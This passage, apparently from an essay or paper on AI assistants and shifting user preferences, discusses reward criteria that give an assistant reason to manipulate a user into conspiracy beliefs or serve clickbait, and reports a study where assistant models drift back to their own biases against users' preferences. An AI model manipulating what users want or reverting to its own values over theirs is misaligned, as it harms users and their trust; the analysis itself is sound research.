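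Shortening the assistant's planning period isn't a general solution either. It removes the reason to convert Bob, since the conversion brings a benefit only in the third round. But clickbait pleases users briefly and damages their trust later, so an assistant that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait that a more farsighted one would avoid.

The model leaves out the distinction between Derek and the young Parfit. R_θ assigns values to changes in the world without referring to what the user will want when those changes happen, so it can't represent a wish to swim only if one still wants to. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob's preferences as unconditional. He never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, and as a believer he would want to see them even if he stopped believing.

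One could include the user's cognitive state in the state of the world, so that each set of preferences counts only while the user has it and scores 0 at other times. If we do this for every cognitive state and add up the scores, the total is the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, because only his current preferences count at any moment. This is the real-time criterion, so treating all of Bob's preferences as conditional on their own persistence gives the assistant the same incentive to convert him. A concurrentist who added up Bob's well-being moment by moment would get the same total, so a theory that seems reasonable for judging how his life went is a poor objective for a system that can change what he wants.

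Each of the eight criteria applies one rule to everything the user wants at a given time, but people want some things only on the condition that they still want them later, and other things regardless. Alice said that the assistant should refuse any later request, so she wanted it to refuse even if she changed her mind. If she had also asked it to book a table for Friday provided she still felt like going out, it should drop the booking if she lost interest. The assistant therefore needs to know more than which preference is newer, though this doesn't settle whether Alice's earlier instruction should override her present request for fast food.

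Present assistants may not even be able to work out what a user currently prefers. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests this with long histories of conversations, generated from a record of an imaginary user's preferences that includes when and why each one changes. A life event changes a preference, and later conversations mention the event without stating the new preference. The assistant is then asked to choose the current preference from several answers, one of which is the old preference. If it picks the old one, it has failed to update.

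In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between a model playing the user and an assistant model with biases of its own. They steered the two models towards the same value or towards opposing values that were equally desirable. When the values were opposed, the side that matched the assistant's original bias often prevailed, and steering that seemed to work early on often faded or reversed within a few turns. The users were models, so the study doesn't show that people's preferences would shift in the same way. It does suggest that an assistant instructed to follow a user's new preference may do so at first and then return to its own.
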